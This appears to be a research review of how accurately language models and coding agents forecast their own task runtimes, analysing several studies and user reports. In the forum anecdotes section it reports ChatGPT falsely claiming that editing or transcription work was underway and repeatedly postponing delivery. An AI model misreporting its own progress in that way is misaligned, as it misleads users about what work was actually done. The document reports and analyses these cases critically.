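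The harness also affects how much a model writes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the same 18 difficult exam questions in Claude Code and in Codex, asking it to work on each for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. It generated about 80 tokens a second in both, but typically wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex. The extra text didn't improve its answers: it got 43 of 54 right in Codex and 48 in Claude Code. Predicting the model's runtime therefore requires knowing how much it writes in a given harness, as well as its speed.

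Retries depend partly on the agent and partly on luck. An agent may rerun a failing test, and a harness may resend a request after a network error. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's runs, the agent's container ran out of memory and lost its connection to the model, and Codex kept retrying until the time limit. The agent could not have predicted this from any description of the task.

The agent also has some freedom over when to stop, because it could always add more tests to a working program or edit a report again. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on the same task for different lengths of time. When they asked for 16 times as long, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long. Its score stayed the same on 64% of tasks and improved on 23%. The agent spent some of the extra time checking earlier work, and in a few runs it sat idle after it appeared to have finished.

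A task's duration depends partly on the agent's choices. To forecast its natural runtime, an agent has to predict its own habits, including how thorough it will be and what it will accept as finished. People face the same problem when they estimate how long they will spend on an essay. But this difficulty can't excuse all of an agent's forecasting error, because thoroughness affects the number of steps and tokens but not the time the model takes to generate each token.

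### How to measure the actual time

Judging the error in a time estimate requires an accurate measurement of the actual time. For an agent, the clock should run from when the agent receives the task until its session ends, excluding software installation beforehand and grading afterwards. For a single reply, the clock should stop at the last token, since the first may appear long before the answer is complete.

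The timer should be outside the agent's environment. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a monotonic timer, which only runs forward and isn't affected by corrections to the computer's clock. The agents could check the time from inside their containers, but they couldn't see or change the recorded runtime.

Network and queue time belong in the total if the question is how long the user will wait, but a researcher should still record them separately where possible, especially for short tasks. The same applies to time an agent spends waiting for a person to approve a command, because that time depends more on the person than on the agent.

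#### Repeated runs and time limits

The same task can take an agent different amounts of time on different runs, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. The agent can find a bug at once in one run and miss it for ten minutes in the next. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes half the time and 20 minutes the other half. The best single forecast on a logarithmic scale is about 14 minutes, which is off by a factor of 1.4 every time. A researcher with only one run per task can't tell this unavoidable error from a bad forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each task once without a requested duration, so some of the deviation they found must come from variation between runs, but they don't have the data to say how much.

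Measuring natural runtime also requires removing time limits. If a limit stops an agent at 50 minutes, the researcher knows only that the task would have taken longer. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiments with requested durations, a cutoff ended three of Fable 5.1's runs on PowerPoint tasks at exactly 50 minutes. Treating 50 minutes as the true time would make a correct forecast of 90 minutes look like an overestimate.

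A study of task duration needs a rule for counting failed runs, preferably one set in advance. An agent that refuses a task after 20 seconds hasn't shown that the task takes 20 seconds. It is harder to decide how to count a run in which the agent works normally, stops and turns out to be wrong. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long they would need to "complete" a task, but measured how long they worked before stopping, which can be very different. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, Fable 5.1 failed all 36 of its runs with requested durations. When an agent can't do a task, its run has a stopping time but no completion time, so a forecast could be longer than the run and still not allow enough time for the work.

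#### What to report with the result

A runtime is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it, so a study should name the exact model, the harness and its version, the reasoning effort, the provider and route, and any speed mode. It should also describe the machine that ran the tools, since a slow computer can lengthen a coding task without slowing the model. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, all agents ran at maximum effort, but their requests went through a mixture of subscriptions, direct developer access and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. WorkOS's test suggests that the route alone might change a runtime by a factor of about 1.4. A difference of that size matters when judging a forecast that is close to the actual runtime, but it can't explain a forecast that is ten times too long.

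Recording the number of tokens and the tool time also lets others recalculate the runtime when speeds change. The example task took 14 minutes, including four minutes of tools and overhead, and generated 48,000 tokens. If the provider doubled the decode rate, the ten minutes of generation would fall to five, and the same run would take nine minutes.

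## How do models answer questions about a single reading or writing task?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of what models answer when a user asks how long they would take to read a book, though researchers have measured how fast models read. The evidence on these answers comes from a few users' complaints and from some summarizing tasks in Garikaparthi's study of short jobs. That study is also the main evidence on how well models predict the time they need for a single piece of writing.

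### Reading

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared eight earlier evaluations of how models handle time or budgets. Only Garikaparthi's asked models to predict their own running time.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, is closely related to this subject, since a model with a good understanding of its own capabilities and circumstances should not answer that it needs thirteen hours to read a novel. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, however, treat knowledge of time as a further question that follows from the dataset. A good score on it can't replace a test of reading-time answers, because a model could correctly answer questions about its maker and its abilities and still give wrong estimates of its reading speed.

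Complaints from ChatGPT users give some idea of how time estimates for long documents can go wrong. In *Will Chat GBT ever actually deliver an edited manuscript?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Alyssa described uploading a 111-page manuscript for editing. ChatGPT summarized it and suggested changes, but when she asked it to make them, it said this would take 48 hours, then kept pushing back the delivery date. Forty-eight hours would be quite a tight deadline for a human editor. But at 270 words a page, the manuscript would be about 30,000 words, or 40,000 tokens, and a model generating 80 tokens a second could rewrite it in a little over eight minutes, so the estimate was about 350 times too long.

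In another forum post, *ChatGTP Is Way, Way Off in Estimating When Project Will Be Done*, a user wanted ChatGPT's help updating a 39-page speech. ChatGPT first gave short estimates, such as 30 minutes. More than five days later, it was still estimating six more hours.

A journalist at TechRadar had a similar experience with a long transcription job. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT wrote that it could not keep working between messages, although it had earlier written that the first stage was in progress. The journalist eventually gave it one page at a time.

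In the TechRadar case no work was going on while the journalist waited, and the same is probably true of the other two. These estimates therefore differ from ordinary forecasting errors, because there was no actual time to compare them with. A good answer would have been "I can do part of this now, but I can't work on it after I reply". The promises look like human-default answers, since a freelancer might well ask for two days and then a bit longer. But people rarely write to a forum about a sensible estimate, so we can't tell from the posts how common such answers are. The posts also concern editing and transcription, which involve much more than reading.

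Reading-time answers would be easy to test properly. A researcher could ask each model how long it would take to read books of several lengths, repeat each question because answers vary, and compare the answers with measured times such as Epoch AI's. The scoring could allow a wide margin of error, since an answer in hours is wrong for any commercial service. Some versions of the question should say "you, the AI" and others just "you", to show whether a model answers correctly only when the question mentions that it is an AI.

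### Forecasts for short tasks

Garikaparthi tested four models on the same 68 tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's service, and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, ran on A100 chips. There were 12 tasks each in code generation and reasoning, 10 each in summarizing and writing, and 8 each in debugging, creative writing and question answering. The tasks took 1 to 90 seconds, depending on the model and the task.

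Each model gave its forecast before doing the task. A program extracted the number from the reply, taking the midpoint if the model gave a range and counting "a few seconds" as three.

| Model | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Correlation | Correlation on logarithmic scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 or −0.13 | −0.03 |
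| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 or 0.03 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasts and actual times lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. The correlations for the two open models differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. This looks careless but changes little, because with 68 tasks a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be clearly distinguishable from zero.

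The paper's abstract says that forecasts overshoot the actual time by four to seven times. That is true of the two OpenAI models only. More than half of the forecasts from each open model were too short. Their mean ratios are still above 1, because a forecast that is ten times too long raises the mean far more than one that is ten times too short lowers it. (At one point the appendix calls Qwen3-8B's median of 0.78 an overestimate, which is simply a mistake.)

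OLMo3-7B overestimated the time for easy tasks and underestimated it for harder ones. Its ratio was 1.79 on tasks that Garikaparthi labeled easy, 0.87 on medium ones, 0.69 on hard ones and 0.39 on very hard ones. Giving nearly the same estimate for every task would produce this pattern, because that estimate would be too long for quick tasks and too short for slow ones.

The setup may have made the open models look worse at telling tasks apart. Garikaparthi capped their replies at 2,048 tokens, so any longer reply was cut off. If many long tasks hit the cap, they would all have taken about the same time, leaving less variation for the models to predict.

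GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, at least to some extent. Garikaparthi suggests that larger models may have learned how long the response to a given kind of request usually is. They would then have a rough token count but not the seconds per token, so they could rank tasks partly correctly and still be far off on the actual times. The paper doesn't report a compression exponent, and a correlation can't replace one, because forecasts could follow actual times quite closely and still grow much too slowly.

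#### Did the prompt suggest the answers?

The forecast prompt asked for a number and a unit, and gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples of the format. These examples may have influenced the forecasts, as examples in prompts sometimes do. According to the paper's recall experiment, GPT-4o's tasks took about 8 seconds and GPT-5's about 19. Multiplying these times by the median forecast ratios gives typical forecasts of 29 seconds for GPT-4o and 116 seconds for GPT-5, nearly the same as the two examples.

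This is a rough calculation, and the correlations show that the models didn't give the same answer every time. GPT-4o also overestimated in the recall experiment, where the prompt had no examples. So the examples can't explain all of the overestimation, but they could account for part of the 6.11 and the 3.60. Running the forecasts again with no examples, or with "3 seconds" and "20 minutes", would show how much.

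The examples might equally have made the overestimates smaller. Asking for an answer in seconds suggests that the task is short, and without that hint a model might have answered in hours.

Garikaparthi's study shows that two models' forecasts were several times too long, but it can't show that they were human durations, because Garikaparthi timed no people. The abstract nevertheless claims that models predict "human-scale minutes" for tasks that take seconds. One of the tasks was to write a regular-expression engine, which would take most programmers hours. A forecast of two minutes would be too long for GPT-5 but far too short for a person.

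### Reasoning, speed and feedback

Garikaparthi also ran GPT-5 on all 68 tasks at four levels of reasoning effort. The median ratio was 7.78 at minimal effort, 8.87 at low, 6.05 at medium and 3.78 at high. Garikaparthi attributes the lower ratios at medium and high effort to the extra time GPT-5 spent reasoning, rather than to better forecasts. The forecasts were too long, so a longer actual duration came closer to them. If the forecasts stayed the same, the drop from 7.78 to 3.78 means that tasks took about twice as long at high effort as at minimal effort.

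Changes in serving speed would have the same effect. OpenAI claims that Ultrafast is up to 14 times faster. If GPT-5's replies sped up that much and its forecasts didn't change, a forecast that had been 6 times too long would become about 85 times too long. The ratio of 6.11 therefore describes GPT-5 on OpenAI's service as it ran during the tests, and a user can't correct every forecast by dividing it by six.

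#### Turning thinking on

Qwen3-8B has an optional thinking mode, in which it generates reasoning tokens before its answer. With thinking on, its median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59, so its forecasts were further below the actual times. The correlation rose to 0.44. Garikaparthi concludes that the model ranks tasks better when it thinks but doesn't allow for the time the thinking takes.

The numbers don't quite support the second half of that claim. According to the paper, thinking multiplied both the output tokens and the time by three to five. If the forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26. A ratio of 0.59 implies that the forecasts became roughly two to four times as long. The model may have allowed for some of its reasoning, but not enough. Or the 2,048-token cap may have cut off many of the thinking runs, so that the actual times rose less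 than the paper suggests.

#### Telling the model about its error

In another experiment, Garikaparthi first had GPT-5 forecast how long five tasks would take and then carry them out. The forecasts were 13.2 times too long on average. In the next prompt, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 its error on one task ("You estimated 120s, actual was 28.8s") and said this was an overestimate by a factor of 4.2. On five new tasks, the forecasts were 2.3 times too long on average.

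Garikaparthi points out that the two sets of tasks were different, so the improvement might not come from the feedback. The paper also argues that GPT-5 can't reliably apply a correction, because it still missed by a factor of two to four on individual tasks. This seems too pessimistic. If the second set had been like the first, forecasts that used the correction perfectly would still have been about three times too long on average (13.2 / 4.2 = 3.1), and GPT-5 did slightly better than that.

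Each set had only five tasks, which is too few to settle whether feedback works. A better experiment would use the same tasks in separate sessions, with feedback in half of the sessions. Garikaparthi advises people who build agents to record how long each type of task takes and look up that figure instead of asking the model for a forecast.

### Which of two tasks takes longer?

Models almost always put randomly chosen pairs of tasks in the right order by duration. A harder set of 26 pairs contained three kinds. In 5 near-identical pairs, the two times differed by less than 5%. In 10 cross-category pairs, tasks of different types took similar times. In 11 counter-intuitive pairs, the task labeled harder was supposed to finish first.

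The paper gives percentages, which work out to these numbers of correct answers. The cross-category row follows by subtraction.

| Pairs | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical (5) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-category (10) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Counter-intuitive (11) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| All (26) | 12 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

Guessing would get 13 of 26 right on average, which is about what the models scored. This is partly because of how Garikaparthi chose the pairs. In one near-identical pair, the tasks took 5.63 and 5.69 seconds. Network delay alone could reverse that order from one run to the next, so even a model that knew its own speed would have to guess.

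The paper therefore relies mostly on the counter-intuitive pairs, and on GPT-5's score of 2 out of 11. Garikaparthi argues that GPT-5 treated a harder label as a sign of a longer task, and that a model with real knowledge of its own timing would not have been misled. The prompt contained only the task descriptions, not the labels. These are the 11 pairs.

| Harder label | Easier label | Times in seconds |
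|---|---|---|
| LRU cache (code) | Logic grid | 9.4 and 10.1 |
| Book chapter | Creative rewrite | 3.85 and 3.72 |
| Regular-expression engine | Historical question | 12.6 and 13.1 |
| Deadlock (debugging) | Medium-length story | 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Game theory | Technical document | 19.3 and 26.7 |
| Medical report | Short story | 15.1 and 22.2 |
| Optimization | User story | 23.3 and 26.0 |
| Legal document | Analogy | 9.2 and 19.7 |
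| Research paper | Age problem | 10.2 and 20.5 |
| FizzBuzz (code) | Swapping variables | 4.7 and 20.3 |
| News article | Email | 5.8 and 9.7 |

The first four pairs differ by less than a second. In the book chapter pair, the harder task was actually slower by these times, and Garikaparthi set the correct answer by a majority vote over six runs. The strength of the evidence from the other seven pairs depends on which two of the eleven GPT-5 got right, and the paper doesn't list GPT-5's answers to individual pairs. If both were among the four close pairs, GPT-5 got all seven clear ones wrong, which would happen by random guessing less than 1% of the time. If both were among the seven, random guessing would get two or fewer of them right about 23% of the time.

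Even with all 11 pairs, the evidence is weak. The paper correctly calculates a 3.3% chance of getting two or fewer right by guessing. But it tested four models, and if all four were guessing, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one would do that badly. The other three got 5 or 6 right, so there is no sign that harder labels misled them.

A more serious problem is that the paper lists only one time for each task and doesn't say which model produced it. The four models generate text at different speeds and write replies of different lengths, so the order could be different for each of them. Garikaparthi says that trivial tasks take commercial models roughly one to three seconds, but swapping variables is labelled trivial and listed at 20.3 seconds. A model could take that long if it wrote a long, unrequested explanation, while another might finish in two seconds. GPT-5's answer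 to that pair could therefore have been correct for GPT-5 even if it was wrong by the listed times.

#### Summaries and reading time

The counter-intuitive pairs are also the closest the study comes to testing reading time. Judging by their names, five of them compare summarizing a document with a small writing or reasoning task. A person needs much longer to read a research paper than to solve a puzzle about people's ages, but a model's prefill is so fast that the length of its answer matters more. The listed time for summarizing the research paper is half that for the age problem.

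Garikaparthi notes the same pattern across the 11 pairs. The tasks with harder labels tended to need a structured answer of limited length, while those with easier labels let the model keep writing.

GPT-5 got only two pairs right in total, so it got at least three of the five document pairs wrong. This could be because it estimated that documents take a long time to read, as they do for people, or because it responded to how difficult the tasks sounded. Five pairs are too few to distinguish these explanations.

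#### When the order is easy

The near-perfect scores on random pairs suggest that models order tasks well when the gap is wide and the usual clues, such as the type of task, suggest the right order. A wide gap alone may not be enough. Three of the counter-intuitive pairs differ by at least a factor of two, and if the listed times apply to GPT-5, it must have got at least one of those wrong.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which task had taken longer after they had completed both, and their answers were not meaningfully better. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment were much better at saying which reply had taken longer, but they were comparing finished texts of very different lengths.

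### Asking after the answer

The models could see their own responses when they made the retrospective estimates in Garikaparthi's study. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, a ratio of 5.2. GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19, a ratio of 1.7. OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, with a median ratio of 0.94.

OLMo3-7B's forecasts came closest to the actual times, but Garikaparthi is probably right to call this a coincidence. The forecasts did not correlate with them, and a model that always answers "30 seconds" will look accurate if its tasks happen to take about that long.

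GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. It overestimated by a factor of about six in its forecasts and less than two in its retrospective estimates, so seeing its own response may have helped. But the retrospective prompt also left out the "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" examples, which may have made GPT-5 less likely to answer "two minutes". GPT-4o also saw its own response and wasn't given the examples, yet its retrospective estimates were worse than its forecasts.

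The published template has an ellipsis after the model's response, which suggests that the prompt cut responses off at a certain length. A model that sees only the first few lines of its response can't judge how many tokens it wrote.

The paper says that the absence of correlation "confirms zero temporal proprioception", meaning the models have no sense of their own timing. Its evidence is a correlation of −0.06 for OLMo3-7B, the same figure it reports for that model's forecasts. It gives no separate correlations for the retrospective estimates of GPT-5 or GPT-4o. The conclusion may well be correct, since nothing in the setup gave the models access to elapsed time, but this experiment doesn't add much support for it.

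### Six jobs with tools

In the last experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o worked on six longer jobs in a ReAct harness, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a command line, Python and a text editor. The table shows the actual times and the ratios for the forecasts and retrospective estimates.

| Job | GPT-5 time | Forecast | After | GPT-4o time | Forecast | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
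| Build a landing page | 53 s | 6.8 | 13 | 8 s | 11 | 1.2 |
| Debug a project | 44 s | 9.5 | 6.8 | 12 s | 15 | 2.5 |
| Analyze data | 41 s | 5.9 | 4.4 | 616 s | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 s | 8.0 | 0.4 | 615 s | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Refactor old code | 67 s | 7.1 | 28 | 609 s | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Build a test suite | 57 s | 26 | 4.8 | 611 s | 2.0 | 0.02 |

GPT-5 completed all six jobs, and every forecast was much too long (the deviation is 9.1). Multiplying the times by the ratios gives forecasts of about 4 to 25 minutes for work that took around a minute. These are well above both examples in the prompt, so GPT-5 can't have copied them. Six jobs are very few, but they are better evidence of a real overestimate than the 68 short tasks.

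GPT-4o's results need more caution. It completed only two of the six jobs, and its other four runs all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds. Four different jobs are unlikely to take such similar times by chance, so a ten-minute limit probably ended them, although the paper doesn't mention one. If so, we don't know how long GPT-4o would have needed to finish those jobs, or whether it could have.

Three of GPT-4o's four forecasts for those runs were too low. The paper's summary of the experiment, that forecasts overshot by five to ten times, fits five of GPT-5's six runs but none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's forecasts ranged from less than half to 15 times the actual time.

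The time limit doesn't explain the errors in the retrospective estimates, because each run lasted ten minutes whether or not the work was finished. GPT-4o estimated that each of these four runs took about half a minute or less. GPT-5 overestimated the refactoring job. It worked for 67 seconds and then gave an estimate equivalent to about 31 minutes, having forecast about eight minutes beforehand. The errors of ten times or more that the abstract mentions come from these jobs, and the retrospective estimates for single replies were much closer.

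### Do newer models do better?

GPT-5 and GPT-4o usually forecast several times longer than they needed for short replies, and GPT-5 did the same on six small tasks with tools. Two small open models tended to underestimate their times and showed almost no sign of distinguishing quick tasks from slow ones. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's opening statement that large language models cannot estimate how long their own tasks take.

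All four models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since released GPT-6 Astra, and no one seems to have repeated these single-reply tests on current models. In the closest later study, from October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that current agents' forecasts are still mostly too high, but they tested tasks that typically take minutes.

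## How well do coding agents forecast their own runtime?

Coding agents usually overestimate how long a task will take, but the size of the error depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. In the largest study so far, one current agent overestimated by a factor of about 1.3 on average and another by a factor of about three. Users report much bigger errors, mostly in plans made before the agent started work.

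### What users report

Replit's coding agent includes timelines in its plans. In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a thread on the company's forum, one user says that the agent always estimates weeks for work that takes a few hours. Another user reminded the agent that it was an AI developer and asked for a more accurate figure. The agent replied that it had been "estimating for a human developer" and revised its estimate to a number of minutes, then finished in half that time.

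These are only anecdotes, and a timeline in a plan isn't necessarily a forecast of the agent's own runtime. The plan may be for the user's team, who have to review the design, test it and wait for approval, and three weeks could be reasonable for them.

A small test avoids some of these problems. *Claude Code in a Crunch* (2026), by the developer subaud, gives estimated and actual times for three short programs that Claude Code wrote from scratch. Agents built each program twice with a relaxed prompt and twice with an urgent one.

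| Program | Prompt | Estimate | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL shortener | Relaxed | 25–30 min | 110 s | 63 s |
| URL shortener | Urgent | 25–30 min | 85 s | 300 s |
| Table parser | Relaxed | 25–35 min | 103 s | 384 s |
| Table parser | Urgent | 25–35 min | 103 s | 720 s |
| Rate limiter | Relaxed | 35–45 min | 164 s | 240 s |
| Rate limiter | Urgent | 25–30 min | 88 s | 420 s |

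All the estimates were too long, by a factor of 5 to 20 according to subaud, though the times in the table give a wider range of about 2 to 29. The estimates hardly differed between programs, while the same program with the same prompt could take seven times as long on the second run. This was one person's test of one product on three tasks, so it can't show how well agents forecast in general.

### Forecasts for 222 tasks

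Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested forecasts on a much larger set of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Of these, 52 are closed-book exam questions and 54 are software tasks, such as rebuilding a program from its compiled version. Another 99 are computer, web and office jobs, such as editing a PowerPoint file, and 17 are research tasks, such as training a small language model. Only about a quarter of the tasks are programming, although the agents are sold as coding tools.

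Each agent received the prompt "How long will it take you to complete this task", followed by the task and a request for a number of minutes. Its forecast was compared with its natural runtime on the task, measured in a separate session. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, and Fable 5.1 worked in Claude Code.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
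| Median natural runtime | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average ratio (geometric mean) | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Deviation | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The three agents had the same median forecast, so Sol's forecasts were the furthest off largely because it finished soonest. Fable 5.1 had the best average ratio, but it also took the longest. It may have estimated its own pace better than Sol did, or its pace may just have been closer to what all three agents forecast.

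Individual forecasts were further off than these averages. Astra's deviation was a factor of 2.9, so a typical miss on a ten-minute job would be a forecast of 29 minutes or about 3.5 minutes. One of its forecasts was 80 hours.

Sol's errors are more consistent, so a user could correct for some of them. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by three would reduce Sol's deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable 5.1's. Sol would then be about as good as the other two at judging how long a particular task takes.

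The compression exponents are close to 1, so the agents' forecasts rise roughly in proportion to actual runtime. When a task takes 16 times as long, Fable 5.1 and Sol typically forecast about 12 times as long, and Astra about 22 times. The 95% intervals for Sol and Astra include 1, while Fable 5.1's has an upper bound of 0.99.

Asking for forecasts in minutes may have inflated the errors on the shortest tasks. In the experiments with requested durations, Fable 5.1 answered some exam questions in about half a minute, so a one-minute forecast for such a question is about double the actual time. Rounding down can also produce a forecast of zero, which a ratio can't usefully score. Fable 5.1 forecast zero minutes for 2 tasks and gave no number for 6 others.

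#### How much of the error could an agent avoid?

Some of the error is unavoidable because an agent's runtime varies between runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't repeat these runs to measure that variation. Repeating them would have been expensive, since model access for a single set was worth about $10,000 at list prices.

Token counts give some idea of how much runs vary. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software issues four times each. The most expensive of a model's four runs on an issue typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. If runtimes also typically vary by a factor of two, the best possible forecasts would have a deviation of about 1.3.

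That leaves most of the 2.6 to 3.8 unexplained. The comparison is rough because it uses token counts instead of times, and they come from older models in a different harness. The variation in subaud's test was also larger. Still, chance could account for most of the agents' errors only if runs were much less predictable than these token counts suggest.

### An hour and a half for almost everything

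In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's preliminary study, where agents rebuilt programs from scratch, the forecasts varied much less from task to task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around an hour and a half, whatever the program. The tasks came from ProgramBench, and agents had only the compiled program and its documentation, with no internet access. A person might need hours or days for one of these tasks.

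That guess happened to be close for Opus 4.8, whose runs averaged 85 minutes, but far too high for GPT-5.5, whose runs averaged 17.5. As a result, 64% of Opus 4.8's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. Even if the agents had swapped their average forecasts, which were 99 minutes for Opus 4.8 and 72 for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 would still have looked far more accurate. Its average forecast would have been 0.85 times its average runtime, and GPT-5.5's would have been 5.7 times.

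GPT-5.5 must have finished sooner than Opus 4.8 because it wrote much less before it stopped. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 blog post from the same project, gives the two models' speeds as 62 and 81 tokens a second, a difference too small to explain the fivefold gap in runtime. More than 80% of the time went to thinking and generating text rather than waiting for tools. GPT-5.5's programs passed 60.5% of the tests on average, against 65.1% for Opus 4.8.

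#### Have the newer agents improved?

The exponents in the ProgramBench study were 0.24 and 0.19, while those for the 222 tasks are around 1. Newer agents may be much better at telling short tasks from long ones, but the tasks also changed, which could explain some or all of the difference.

ProgramBench tasks are all of one kind, so an agent has to judge how much harder one program is than another. The larger suite includes exam questions that take about a minute and research projects that can take many hours, so an agent could get a high exponent on it with a crude rule, such as predicting a minute or two for a question and an hour for a program.

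Variation between runs also lowers the exponent more when the tasks are similar in length. Take an ideal forecaster that always gives the typical duration of each task. Its exponent would be

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variance of typical durations between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ the variance between runs of the same task, both on a logarithmic scale. If the two are equal, the ideal forecaster gets 0.5. If tasks vary nine times as much as runs, it gets 0.9. Exponents of 0.24 and 0.19 are probably too low for this to be the whole explanation, but an exponent of 0.89 might be about as good as any forecaster could manage.

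Calculating the exponent separately for each benchmark would show how much the agents have really improved. If the newer agents still give nearly the same forecast for every ProgramBench task, they have mostly learned to recognize types of task.

#### More information didn't help

In a follow-up study on ProgramBench, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied how much information Opus 5 and Sol had before making a forecast. The agents saw the task prompt alone, the prompt and the program's documentation, or both plus a sandbox where they could try things out. Each agent gave three forecasts for every task.

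Neither agent became consistently more accurate with more information, and Sol's predicted runtimes got longer. This may seem odd, since people can usually estimate a job better after looking through it than after reading one paragraph about it.

A likely reason the documentation didn't help Sol is that it described the program but not how long Sol tends to work. Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. The documentation would have shown it more features to build, which is a good reason to forecast more time, but Sol didn't then work for longer. Opus 5 had a median runtime of 93 minutes and adjusted its runtime to the task, so information about the program should have been more useful to it. It is harder to explain why the documentation didn't help Opus 5 either.

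The agents' forecasts don't seem to allow for the harness either. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Fable 5's forecasts for ProgramBench tasks differed by no more than 20% between Claude Code and Codex. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later ran Fable 5.1 in both harnesses, with requested durations, it typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex. The models and conditions differ slightly, but if runtimes differ that much between harnesses, an agent can't give the same forecast in both and be right each time.

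### Why an earlier report gave larger errors

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, the August post, reports much larger errors than the October paper. Forecasts were about 3 times too long for Fable 5 and 7 times too long for Sol. On successful runs, which the post defines as scoring at least 95%, they were 3.1 and 9.9 times too long. The paper's averages are 1.3 for Fable 5.1 and about 3 for Sol.

The change for Fable may be partly due to a new model, since the post tested Fable 5 and the paper tested Fable 5.1. That can't explain the change for Sol, because the post and the paper both tested it.

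The success filter raised Sol's figure from 7 to 9.9, and it may have done so by increasing the share of exam questions among the runs counted. Agents tend to overestimate short tasks the most, and exam questions are short and easy to score 95% on, because an answer is either right or wrong. Sol later got 94% of the questions from one exam right and 75% from the other. If it did equally well in the earlier study, questions made up about half of its 136 successful runs, compared with a third of all its runs. But the same reasoning applies to Fable 5, and the filter barely changed its figure.

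The mix of tasks also changed between the two versions. Exam questions fell from 33% of the earlier suite (78 of 235 tasks) to 23% in the paper. A smaller share of these short tasks should reduce the average error, but this can't be the main reason Sol's error fell from 7 to 3. If both figures are geometric means, and exam questions and other tasks each had the same average error in both studies, Sol would have had to overestimate exam questions by over 5,000 times as much as other tasks for the change in mix to explain the drop.

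Another possible reason is that the post used a different kind of average. It is unclear how it calculated the 3 and the 7. An arithmetic mean gives much more weight to the worst overestimates than a geometric mean does. If one forecast is exactly right and another is 16 times too long, the arithmetic mean ratio is 8.5 and the geometric mean is 4. If the errors in the paper follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the arithmetic means would be about 6 for Sol and 2.6 for Fable 5.1, close to the figures in the post. This is a guess, and changes in the other tasks or in serving speed may also have contributed.

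Judging by the paper's average, someone who read the post in August and began dividing Sol's forecasts by seven would have replaced estimates that were far too long with estimates of less than half the actual time.

### Are people any better?

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that their agents overestimate instead. An agent that overestimates is less likely to miss a deadline, but the user may set aside an afternoon for a job that takes ten minutes.

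According to the blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, 33% of software developers' estimates for tasks of a few hours are accurate, 66% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. These figures fit a deviation of about 1.8, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The agents did worse, with deviations of 2.6 to 3.8.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Developers often estimate work on a program they know, and can remember how long similar jobs took. The agents faced unfamiliar tasks in fresh sessions, with no record of earlier runs. The tasks also took anywhere from about a minute to many hours, and such a wide range makes it easier to be off by a factor of three.

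The same blog post argues that models have little data for learning to estimate task duration. Public datasets of software tasks usually contain the developers' estimates, often in points rather than hours, but much less often the actual time. Some researchers score models on how closely they match the human estimates, which rewards a model for repeating people's mistakes. But this shortage concerns data on human work, and a company that runs a coding agent can time every session, so it could collect far more data on the agent's runtimes than anyone has on how long developers take.

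Human task times, even if known exactly, would be only a limited guide to an agent's runtime. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens that agents used with experts' estimates of how long each issue would take a developer. Agents generally used more tokens on issues with longer estimates, but the rank correlation was only 0.32. On about 11% of issues rated at over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than the average for issues rated at under 15 minutes. If runtime follows token use, an agent that divided a good estimate of human time by a constant would therefore get many individual tasks wrong.

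### Do agents underestimate their budgets?

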